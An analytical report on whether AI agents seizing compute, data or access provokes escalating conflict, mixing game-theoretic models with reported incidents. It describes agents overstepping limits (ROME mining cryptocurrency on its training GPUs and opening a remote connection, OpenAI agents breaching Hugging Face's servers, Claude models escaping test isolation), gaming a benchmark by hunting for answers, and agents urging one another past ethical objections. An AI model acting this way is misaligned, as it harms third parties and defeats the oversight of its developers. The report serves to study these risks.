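# Unilateral resource acquisition by AI agents and the escalation of conflicts

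## Taking a resource first and leaving others to respond: the question and its terms

An AI agent acquires a resource unilaterally when it takes something useful, such as computing power, money or access to other systems, without the agreement of the people or organisations that hold it or have a claim to it. Those who lose out often learn of it only afterwards, and can then accept the loss, try to reverse it, or retaliate. Scholars of international relations have long studied the same situation between states, mostly in disputes over territory. It is a newer question whether such seizures by AI agents would reliably lead to escalating conflict among companies, governments, private individuals or other AI agents, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines the terms.

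### One case and its terms

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, rent processors in the same data centre. Birch has booked a block of two thousand processors from Monday. Over the weekend, Alder's software is running unattended on a job that is behind schedule. It uses a gap in the booking system to extend its own session and occupy the whole block. Nobody at Alder ordered this or knows about it. Birch's engineers find out on Monday morning, when their job does not start.

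Alder's software is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task through many steps, using tools and acting on outside systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act directly on connected systems. To count as an agent in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, a system must do most of its work alone, turning to its principal for critical decisions. In practice, it must also be able to write to a computer and choose its own tools. The principal is the person, company or state the agent acts for, here Alder.

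Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, concede that the line between an agent and other AI systems is not always clear. A plain scheduling script could also have extended the booking, but somebody would have written a rule for doing so. An agent may extend it without anyone having written such a rule.

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. A seizure is when an actor takes a resource, whether compute or something else, without the consent of those who hold or claim it. The target is the actor that loses out from the seizure and must decide how to respond. Birch is a target even though it was not using the processors on Saturday, because it had a claim to them.

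This definition depends mainly on consent. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest, while other diners go without. This is sharp practice but not a seizure, because each restaurant accepted the booking and no other diner had a claim to the table. By contrast, the agent in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* removed another participant from a place that person already held while trying to move its user up the waiting list.

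Safety researchers often define resource acquisition by the scope the agent's principal intended, rather than by whether the target consented. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defines it as an agent obtaining computational, financial or informational resources beyond its intended scope. The paper groups this with self-replication and resistance to shutdown, and treats all three as signs that the agent's objective has diverged from the intended one. If Alder's managers had told the agent to take the block, the agent would have stayed within its scope, but Birch would have been no better off.

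Sometimes an agent takes resources from its own principal. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* describes how the experimental agent ROME diverted processors from its own training to mine cryptocurrency. More often the loss falls on outsiders. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by late September 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of possible effects of its models on their systems.

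### The fait accompli

*Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018) uses a robbery to explain the strategy behind many seizures. A criminal with a gun meets a wealthy man holding his wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over, which is coercion. Or he can grab the wallet and bet that the man will not attack him to recover it. This third option is a fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact"), a limited seizure made in the hope that the other side will accept the loss rather than escalate.

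Altman gives one example of each among states. Iraq used brute force against Kuwait in 1990, Germany obtained the Sudetenland by coercion in 1938, and Russia took Crimea by fait accompli in 2014, betting that neither Ukraine nor NATO would attack to get it back. In the data centre, brute force would mean disabling Birch's accounts so thoroughly that Birch could not contest anything Alder did. Coercion would mean threatening to leave a joint project unless Birch released its booking. A fait accompli would mean filling the block and counting on Birch to find other machines.

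A fait accompli leaves the victim able to fight, so its success depends on whether the victim chooses to. Altman stresses that calculated risk is therefore central to it, and that it is viable only when the taker's aims are limited. Someone who has lost a wallet may let it go, but has less reason to if they expect to lose their house next. Unlike a coercer, the taker doesn't need to make a credible threat beforehand, though credibility helps it keep what it took afterwards. Surprise often helps too.

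Seizures by AI agents fit this description only in part. Alder's agent may have had no representation of Birch and may have extended its session only because the booking system allowed it. In that case, it seized the time without betting that Birch would give way, so the seizure was not a fait accompli in the strict sense. The difference could affect the risk of a fight. A taker who is making that bet has reason to pick a target that will probably give way and to take little enough that it does, and an agent with no model of the target lacks that reason. Birch, however, would see much the same thing on Monday morning in either case.

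### Giving way, taking back and escalating

Birch can give way, either by buying capacity elsewhere or by complaining and doing nothing more. Altman counts even sanctions as giving way, treating them as a form of protest by a state that has in effect relented, but this seems too generous when the sanctions reach well beyond the thing taken. Birch can instead take back in kind and stop there, either by getting the data centre to clear the block or by clearing it itself. Or it can escalate, which means responding more severely or more widely than the act it answers, such as by breaking into Alder's own systems or cutting Alder off from every service that Birch runs.

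Some responses fall between these. Altman suggests that if China seized only the largest of the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims, Japan might respond by occupying the smaller islands that remain vacant. Japan would not recover the island it lost, but its response would be about as large as China's seizure and would not require an attack, so it is closer to taking back in kind than to escalation.

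Military analysts draw a similar distinction. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a study by the American research organisation RAND, lists fifteen factors that bear on a policy's escalatory risk. One is whether an action is more than a response in kind and a significant step up from what the two sides have been doing to each other. The study takes its definition of escalation from an earlier RAND study, *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues, 2008), which defines it as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant.

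On that definition, whether an act is escalatory depends partly on how the participants see it, and they may disagree. Suppose Birch clears the block itself and in doing so wipes three days of Alder's unsaved results. Alder's loss is the same whatever the reason, but the kind of escalation differs. Morgan and colleagues would call it deliberate if Birch meant to destroy the results, to gain an advantage or to teach Alder a lesson. They would call it inadvertent if Birch knew the results would be lost but thought nobody would mind, because Birch then acted on purpose without seeing its act as escalatory, while Alder did see it that way. If Birch's technician cleared the wrong machines, the escalation was accidental.

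Anyone who counts escalations therefore has to decide whose view to use. It is safer to compare the act and the response from an outside view, and to record separately how each side saw them. Mazarr and colleagues supply the dimensions for such a comparison. A conflict can spread to new places, its aims can grow, the violence can increase, or the parties can turn to more destructive techniques. If Alder and Birch had already been quarrelling for months, the seizure was itself an escalation. Counting that escalation as an effect of the seizure would make the link between seizures and escalation true by definition, so only what happens after the seizure can be evidence of its effects.

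### What "reliably" would require

To say that seizures reliably cause escalation is to claim that escalation follows them most of the time, and also that it follows more often than it would in similar disputes in which nobody seized anything. Write S for a seizure, E for escalation and X for the circumstances of the dispute, such as the stakes, the existing hostility and the relative strength of the two sides. The claim is then that P(E | S, X) is high and that the difference

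P(E | S, X) − P(E | no S, X)

is clearly greater than zero.

The rate of escalation after seizures can be high even if seizures barely raise it, and the reverse is also possible. If 60 of every 100 seizures lead to escalation, but so do 58 of every 100 comparable quarrels without a seizure, then seizing the resource adds almost nothing to the risk. If the numbers are instead 10 and 1, seizing the resource makes escalation ten times as likely, which is a good reason to worry about seizures, but 90 of every 100 seizures still don't lead to escalation. There is no agreed threshold for a "high" rate, though in ordinary speech something that happens "reliably" happens well over half the time.

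The comparison matters because disputes are dangerous to begin with. *Back to the Brink*, a study by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, counts more than 450 international crises since the end of the First World War. Of these, 45% involved no violence, so more than half involved some. If half of the crises containing a particular kind of act involved violence, that rate would seem alarming until it was compared with the rate for other crises.

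Altman thinks that a miscalculated Russian or Chinese fait accompli is probably the most likely pathway to war with either country. This is a claim about how a war would start if one did, and it is easy to misread as the probability that a seizure leads to war. The claim could be true even if the great majority of such seizures ended quietly.

Similar disputes without a seizure are hard to find because takers choose when to act. If they mostly take from targets they expect to give way, the seizures on record will escalate less often than seizures chosen at random would. That record could therefore understate the danger from an agent that seizes things without regard to the target.

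Mazarr and colleagues argue that escalatory risk is nonlinear, perceptual and subjective, and that no single number can express it. This seems right as a warning against assigning a percentage to one planned action in advance. It is a weaker objection to calculating a frequency from many past cases, which is what the word "reliably" requires, though that frequency may hide large differences between kinds of cases.

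### Four pairings of actors

The largest of those differences is probably who the parties are. In a dispute between states, no higher authority can force the taker to return the resource, and both sides may have armies. Companies have contracts, courts, police and often a shared supplier, so Birch can ask the data centre to settle the matter. Some of RAND's fifteen factors, such as a persistent rivalry or an ongoing crisis, apply readily to companies too. Others, such as human casualties or the nuclear balance, have no counterpart in a dispute over processors.

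When an AI agent takes a resource from humans, there may be no principal who wanted it to, and the people affected may be able to switch it off. The conflict could then escalate if people shut down far more systems than the one at fault, or if the agent resists correction. When one AI agent takes a resource from another, the taking and the response can both happen before any person looks. Hammond and colleagues also note that developers can easily duplicate software agents, and that an agent may often deal with others very similar to itself. In their view, problems such as private information and weak commitments are not specific to AI, but AI systems differ from humans and corporations in ways that change both the form these problems take and the possible remedies.

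An incident can change from one pairing to another partway through. While managers at Alder and Birch decide what happens next, the dispute is between companies. If Birch has its own agent that monitors its bookings and automatically retakes lost capacity, the first few exchanges are between agents, and the companies then have to deal with the result. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents serving different actors can still come into conflict when those actors' interests diverge, so making each agent faithful to its principal would not be enough to prevent such disputes.

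We may therefore learn little about one pairing from evidence about another. We can learn about governments from how they have responded to losing an island, but we would need a further argument to show that a company, or a program guarding a company's bookings, responds in the same way.

### From the taking to the reply

Before the target of a seizure can escalate, it has to discover the loss, assign blame by working out who carried out the act and on whose authority (attribution), and choose a response. These steps can be days apart. According to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI realised only after that announcement that the agent was its own.

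For a single round, the probability that the target escalates against the actual taker is a product:

P(discovery) × P(correct blame | discovery) × P(escalation | discovery and correct blame).

With made-up values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the formula gives 0.28. A target that escalates half the time when it knows what happened and who did it would therefore escalate against the taker in just over a quarter of all seizures. The formula leaves out mistaken blame, where the target escalates against somebody who took nothing. Seizures that nobody discovers appear in no record, so an escalation rate calculated from published incidents will tend to overstate the rate for all seizures.

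If Birch takes the processors back, Alder or its agent must choose how to respond, and each further round brings another opportunity to escalate. Suppose the chance of escalation is one in ten in every round, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. The probability that somebody has escalated after n rounds is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which exceeds one half at the seventh round. Real rounds are unlikely to be independent, since anger or fatigue may build up and the two sides may come to terms. But two people who trade moves once a week would take almost two months to complete seven rounds, while two programs could do it in seconds.

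## What AI agents have taken without permission, and what those affected did

Alder's agent took Birch's processors because its own job was late and more processors would speed it up. Economists and AI theorists have worked out some of the conditions under which an agent with almost any goal would gain by acquiring resources. Their reasoning can now be compared with real incidents, most of them from tests or training runs at AI companies.

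### Why an agent would take resources at all

The processors have instrumental value for Alder's agent, meaning they are useful for something else it is doing. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that computation, information, energy, money, tools and human cooperation can all have instrumental value, even to a system whose objective does not include acquiring them. They also state precisely the idea that more resources are better.

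A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and V(π) is the expected value of following it, measured by the agent's own criterion. Let Π₁ be the set of policies open to the agent now, and Π₂ a larger set that contains all of them and some new ones. If the old policies stay available at no extra cost and keep their value, then

sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

where "sup" is the highest value that the agent can reach or get arbitrarily close to. This holds because anything the agent could achieve with the smaller set it can still achieve with the larger one. Alder's agent could leave the two thousand extra processors idle and be no worse off.

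The two sides of the inequality may be equal, in which case the extra resources are useless. The inequality also concerns the best policy available, and a trained system may follow a worse one. Its main limit is that it assumes gaining new options has no drawbacks. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, real acquisition can take time, change the environment and provoke responses. If Birch reacts, Alder's agent can no longer count on finishing its job undisturbed on the processors it started with. That option has then lost value, so the inequality no longer applies, and whether the agent benefits from taking the block depends on what Birch does.

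Birch's reaction restrains the agent only if the agent's criterion includes it. If the criterion is only whether the job finishes by Monday, the agent gives no weight to a lawsuit against Alder on Tuesday, although the prospect of one might well have stopped Alder's managers.

Writers often cite two earlier works to support stronger claims. Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Turner and colleagues (2021) identified mathematical conditions under which optimal policies tend to keep options open. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither work shows that a particular trained system will behave this way, which has to be determined by observation.

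### Gans's model of an AI that takes everything

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) examines a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips ends up turning all available resources into paperclips. Gans uses a model with explicit costs to ask when that would be the AI's best choice.

He places people in order of strength s, from 0 to 1, and gives the person at strength s an amount f(s) of a resource. Anyone can take everything from anyone weaker, a set-up he adapts from the "jungle" economy of Piccione and Rubinstein (2007). The AI starts with no strength and no resources, but it can build its strength up to a level y at a cost of c(y). It is then left with

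∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

This amount keeps growing with y as long as f(y) > c′(y), meaning that the next person's holdings are worth more than the cost of becoming strong enough to take them. If that is true at every level, the AI's best choice is y = 1, and it takes everything. It also has to fund each increase in strength from what it has already taken, so the first step must be free. Gans notes that philosophers usually assume the AI would start by persuading people or trading services with them.

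How much the AI takes depends heavily on the cost of strength, c(y). Suppose everyone holds one unit, so that f(s) = 1. If c(y) = y²/4, the marginal cost y/2 never reaches 1 and the AI takes everything. If c(y) = y², the marginal cost 2y reaches 1 at y = ½, and the AI stops after taking the holdings of the weaker half, only because more strength would cost more than the holdings it would bring.

Nobody fights back in this economy. People lose nothing by using their strength, weaker people cannot form coalitions, and whoever is weaker loses. All taking is what Altman calls brute force. We can therefore use the model to work out how much an AI would take from people who cannot respond, but not whether people would escalate if they could respond.

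Gans then argues that the AI may choose not to seek power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI specialised in gaining power. A paperclip AI that switched one on would face the same problem humans face with AI, because it would have created something stronger than itself with a different goal. The new AI would put all resources, including the paperclip AI's, into gaining more power, and no paperclips would be made. The paperclip AI therefore does better by never switching it on. It can still use research AIs, because they have no strength and it can withhold resources from them. It then acquires everything through voluntary trade.

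Gans considers the objection that a very capable AI might be better than humans at writing a goal for its successor, such as handing over whatever resources it takes and then stopping. He replies that the successor could never be certain it was no longer needed and, because being switched off is irreversible, might keep accumulating power. A second objection is that a single AI might become stronger while keeping its original goal. Gans concedes that he cannot settle whether this is possible, and that if it is, the AI would take everything after all.

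This second objection seems decisive for today's agents. Alder's agent needed no successor to extend a booking. Gans's argument also requires an AI to foresee what another system would do with the power it gains, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face freely passed stolen access to one another.

### ROME and the diverted processors

The clearest case of an agent taking compute is ROME, which mined cryptocurrency on the processors used to train it. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper in which its developers introduced it, reports that ROME also probed the internal network and opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. According to the paper, the task instructions did not request any of these actions, and the tasks did not require them.

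The first sign was a burst of alerts from Alibaba Cloud's firewall early one morning. The team initially treated them as an ordinary security incident, perhaps a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred irregularly over several training runs, and the team found that they coincided with the agent's actions only after comparing the alert times with the training records. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reported that the alarms went off and ROME was stopped, which makes the episode sound shorter than it was.

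The developers could stop the mining but could not recover the processor time it had used. They mention higher operating costs and legal and reputational exposure, but give no figure. They responded by sorting the unsafe behaviour into categories, building a system that set traps for the agent inside ordinary tasks, and producing examples of safe conduct for later training. The agent belonged to the same organisation whose resources it took, so there was nobody to retaliate against.

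*Let It Flow* calls the mining an instrumental side effect of training an agent by trial and reward to use tools. That may be right, but there is little evidence that the mining was instrumental. If the tasks did not require it, it is unclear what the agent would have used the money for. Training could equally have happened to produce the behaviour without it serving any goal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

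Much more is known about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI states in its technical report that its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials for its cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private test data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Along the way, they used someone's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1 and a customer's application running on the cloud platform Modal.

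Most of what was taken was information, so Hugging Face still had it afterwards. This differs from ROME's mining and the dispute between Alder and Birch, where one party's use of a processor prevents another from using it.

No one at OpenAI intended the attack. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and went looking for answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board. Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research reports in a summary of an outside investigation that about 1,200 agents used the board. The agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it.

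The agents gained nothing from the effort. They had read a public description of the test and inferred that the scorer would check how they had reached each answer, but OpenAI's own version did not check this. The theoretical case for acquisition therefore needs to account for agents acting on their estimate of what a thing is worth, which can be wrong. A target that sees the agent had nothing to gain may conclude that it must have had a hidden motive.

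Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical and left the board. One objected to running unauthorised code on a real company's system but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with. This lack of discernment is close to the opposite of the foresight that Gans's argument requires. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. If other targets interpret intrusions as generously, they will have less reason to escalate.

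OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, to ask whether its own data had been affected. An alert in OpenAI's research systems on 19 July seemed unrelated at first. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

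Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and on 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it.

Hugging Face could replace its credentials, and a change that the agents proposed to its source code never reached a released version. The exposure of private data was harder to fix because the agents had copied some of it into public datasets. Even if those copies are deleted, someone else may have kept one.

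OpenAI stopped the running evaluations soon after the alert. On 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and blocked the test from running again. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. OpenAI (2026) presented itself and Hugging Face as partners in dealing with the incident in its public statement of 21 July. Hugging Face seems to have treated OpenAI as a partner too, at least by comparing evidence with it.

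### Breaches at other companies and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and that by the end of the month Anthropic had announced that its Claude models had gained unintended access to the systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. One model reached a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets. In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case of a Claude model entering someone else's systems.

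Anthropic already had the transcripts and began searching them for intrusions after a competitor announced one. People are therefore more likely to discover a seizure when they have a reason to look, and the published cases are probably a small part of the total. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

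*OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an agent reached files on a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that no patient records were found. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, places the case among incidents that occurred during training or evaluation, so probably no one directed the agent there. He also mentions incidents in which an agent accessed a research organisation's non-public data and an agent altered a third party's database. Altering a database can do more harm than reading it, because the owner may go on relying on false entries.

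The portal case is of limited use for predicting how states react. A foreign company's software entering a government system could start a diplomatic dispute, but this system was a statistics service and the agent had no government behind it. A state that found the same intrusion in a defence network, and could not tell whose agent it was, would have far more reason to suspect an attack.

### Agents that people sent on purpose

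In the incidents above, the agents did things their developers had not asked for. In the autumn of 2026, people also deliberately used agents in intrusions.

TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes how Cathedral, a company that works on offensive and defensive cyber operations for the American government, tried to break into Anthropic's systems under its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. Cathedral's human researchers failed for several days, and its agents then found a way in within 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information, staff messages and some customers' contact details. Anthropic says that its monitoring had flagged some of this before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything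 it had done.

Anthropic had invited people to look for weaknesses, so it had consented to some of this activity. The two companies disagree about how much. A company that believes it acted within its permission will probably see any penalty as unprovoked.

Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, announced on 30 October that an external actor had used AI agents to enter its internal systems and see customers' names, email addresses and roles. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*, the company warned its customers, fixed the flaws, hired outside experts and used language models to search for more. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity had blocked an autonomous agent seeking credentials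 for its cloud computing account. Related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies. Anyone who holds these credentials may be able to use computing capacity at the owner's expense, so this case resembles the taking of compute in the example of Alder and Birch.

### How the parties responded

Where the aftermath is documented, the target or the developer first contained the problem by cutting off access, replacing credentials or shutting down the agent. In the terms used above, these responses are either repair or taking back in kind. Anthropic ended Cathedral's access to Anthropic's systems but is not reported to have interfered with Cathedral's systems.

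Disclosure usually follows, but often after a long time. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on the security company Manifold's list of 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. OpenAI took ten days from its agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers. If the target learns of the intrusion, a 70-day delay gives its anger time to fade, but may also make it suspect a cover-up.

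OpenAI went beyond containment and paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI said the pause had set back its research significantly. None of the targets had forced it to do this. Hugging Face might have demanded something similar if OpenAI had refused, and one reason no fight followed may be that OpenAI, the party responsible, accepted a large setback before anyone asked it to.

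*First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and accessed personal data. Such an inquiry can end in a penalty, but it is less likely than a private reprisal to provoke a further response, because it follows rules that existed before the breach and gives the accused party a chance to answer. Fewer rules govern what companies must reveal. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, compared the present situation to the Wild West in remarks to IT Brew.

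The published accounts of how Hugging Face, Anthropic and Chainalysis responded describe repairs, investigations and, in Anthropic's case, a complaint. None describes a counterattack. But if targets struck back half the time, three cases in a row without a counterattack would still occur one time in eight. Chainalysis spoke only of an external actor and may not have known whom to strike, and if its case is excluded, the figure is one in four. A company that broke into its attacker's systems would also probably be breaking the law and would be unlikely to announce it, and a state that retaliated covertly would not announce it either. These cases don't support the idea that seizures by AI agents reliably lead to escalation, but they are too few to rule it out.

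### Why the sample is weak

Manifold's list ran to 30 October and covers incidents up to September 2026, so it would miss a September intrusion that took the median 70 days to become public. IT Brew reports that only 24% of the incidents (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. Manifold sells security for AI systems, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but that is more likely to affect which incidents it includes than the figures on disclosure.

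The best-known cases also had features that make a fight unlikely. They came from tests and training runs, so the developer gained no market share or military position from what its agents took. Hugging Face lost some private data and much staff time, but its business carried on. OpenAI was easy to identify once the evidence was assembled. It was already a customer of Hugging Face, and it said publicly that the incident should never have happened. A target has little to gain by punishing a party that has apologised, is helping with the repairs and has shut down the system at fault. We should expect targets to be less patient when the taker keeps what it took or denies having taken it.

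Developers wrote most of the accounts, or decided what outsiders could examine. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack on site. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) points out. That period leaves out the warning signs of May and June, as well as the days in which OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened and decided how to treat each other. OpenAI's own report covers both, including some facts that embarrass the company. Still, the account of how the two companies dealt with each other comes largely from OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. According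 to The Decoder, METR has since called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

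## Whether the target gives way: a model of a seizure

The incidents on record are too few to show how often the target of a seizure would fight back. Another approach is to model what the target stands to gain or lose by fighting, and work out when it would do better to give way. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) gives the target this choice, which the weaker side in Gans's model does not have. The two economists had territory in mind, such as Crimea and the islands that China has built in the South China Sea, but their mathematics does not require the resource to be land.

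### The rules of the game

Two players hold shares of a resource, and the shares add up to one. Each player values a share x at u(x), scaled so that u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Each increase in a share adds less value than an equal increase before it, so a player minds losing a tenth of the resource more than it would enjoy gaining a tenth.

Each player first decides, without seeing what the other does, whether to claim more than it holds. A claim costs the claimant an amount c, which covers equipment and manpower as well as sanctions and lost goodwill. The cost can be negative, for instance if a government gains at home by looking tough. Each player knows its own c but only the range of possible values for the other's. Both know everything else about the game.

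Nobody can withdraw a claim, which Baliga and Sjöström compare to an irrevocable order to cross a boundary. Alder's agent, running unattended over a weekend, is similar. If neither side makes a claim, nothing changes. If both do, their claims are incompatible and conflict follows at once. If only one does, the other side becomes the target, sees the claim, and either concedes or fights.

The winner of a conflict takes the whole resource, and each side loses φ by fighting. A player's strength λ is its probability of winning when both sides have made claims, so the two strengths add up to one. A lone claimant that meets resistance wins with probability λ + θ, where θ is the first-mover advantage. θ is negative if defending is easier than attacking.

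The target therefore makes the last decision before any fight. Khrushchev once told an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to the United States. Asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, he said no, but added that the Americans were the ones who would have to cross a frontier. *Salami Tactics* (2021) similarly argues that when a target can undo a change only by direct military confrontation, it knows that the resulting war would be of its own making.

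### The largest claim a target accepts

A target of strength λ that fights a lone claimant wins with probability λ − θ and pays φ whether it wins or loses. Fighting is therefore worth λ − θ − φ to it. It concedes if the share left to it is worth at least as much. The smallest share it will accept, η, satisfies

u(η) = λ − θ − φ

or is zero if the right-hand side is zero or negative. The claimant's best claim is 1 − η. If it claimed less, it would leave behind something the target would have given up, and if it claimed more, it would get a fight that it likes less than the concession. A larger first-mover advantage or a costlier conflict makes η smaller, so the target gives up more.

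Suppose Alder and Birch each hold half of 4,000 processors and are equally strong, so λ = 0.5. Let φ = 0.2, θ = 0.1 and u(x) = √x. Then √η = 0.2, so η = 0.04. Alder can claim 96% of the processors, and Birch will accept keeping 160 of its 2,000.

Birch accepts such a poor deal partly because value grows with the square root of the share, which makes the first 4% of the processors worth a fifth as much as all of them. If value were proportional to the share, Birch would accept no less than 20%.

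### How often two claims collide

Whether a claim is worth its cost depends on what the other side does. Before subtracting c, Alder gains the following by claiming:

- if Birch also claims: (λ − φ) − u(η) = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.10
- if Birch does not: u(1 − η) − u(½) = 0.980 − 0.707 = 0.273

Let p be the probability that Birch claims. Alder claims whenever its c is below the average of these two gains, weighted by p and 1 − p. Birch reasons in the same way. If claim costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that c is below any given level in that range is equal to that level, so p must satisfy

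p = 0.10p + 0.273(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.233. Both sides claim, and conflict occurs, with probability p², or about 5.4%. One side claims and the other concedes with probability 2p(1 − p), or about 35.7%. In the remaining 59% of cases, nothing happens.

The table shows how these results change with θ, φ and the range of claim costs. Strength stays at 0.5 and utility remains the square root of the share.

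| θ | φ | Range of claim costs | Largest accepted claim | Chance that each side claims | Conflict | Unopposed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 5.4% | 35.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 7.0% | 38.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 4.1% | 32.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 6.0% | 37.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 4.4% | 33.2% |
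| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 16.4% | 48.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 33.3% | 48.8% |

With the values in the top row, about 13% of the disputes in which someone makes a claim end in conflict. Claims therefore don't reliably lead to conflict in the model, although they do raise the risk, since there is no conflict without one. Because the values are invented, the percentages don't show how often real seizures lead to war. The comparisons between rows are more useful. Doubling the first-mover advantage adds less than two percentage points to the risk of conflict, while halving the range of claim costs triples it.

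If no claim cost more than 0.10, each side would gain by claiming regardless of what the other did, and every dispute would end in conflict. This result depends on neither side seeing the other's claim in time to concede. Baliga and Sjöström mention a version of the game in which, when both sides have decided to claim, one sometimes does so before the other. Some of those disputes would end in a concession.

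Their historical example of a collision is the border conflict between China and India. From 1958, both countries pushed forces into remote and mostly unoccupied mountains where they had never jointly marked the boundary. Neither wanted a war, but once their troops were in place neither could back down, and they fought one in the autumn of 1962.

### When one side's aggression encourages the other's

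In the worked example, Alder gains 0.273 by claiming if Birch is passive but only 0.10 if Birch also claims. The more likely Birch is to claim, the less attractive a claim is to Alder. Aggression is then a strategic substitute, as in the game of chicken, where a driver who is sure the other will not swerve does better to swerve.

Now let θ = 0.4 and φ = 0.05. The gain from claiming is 0.29 if Birch is passive and 0.40 if Birch claims. Aggression is now a strategic complement, meaning that each side has more reason to claim if it expects the other to. This is because a passive side that faces a claim keeps only a quarter of one per cent of the resource, worth 0.05 to it, whereas claiming as well would give it an even chance of winning a fight with small losses, worth 0.45.

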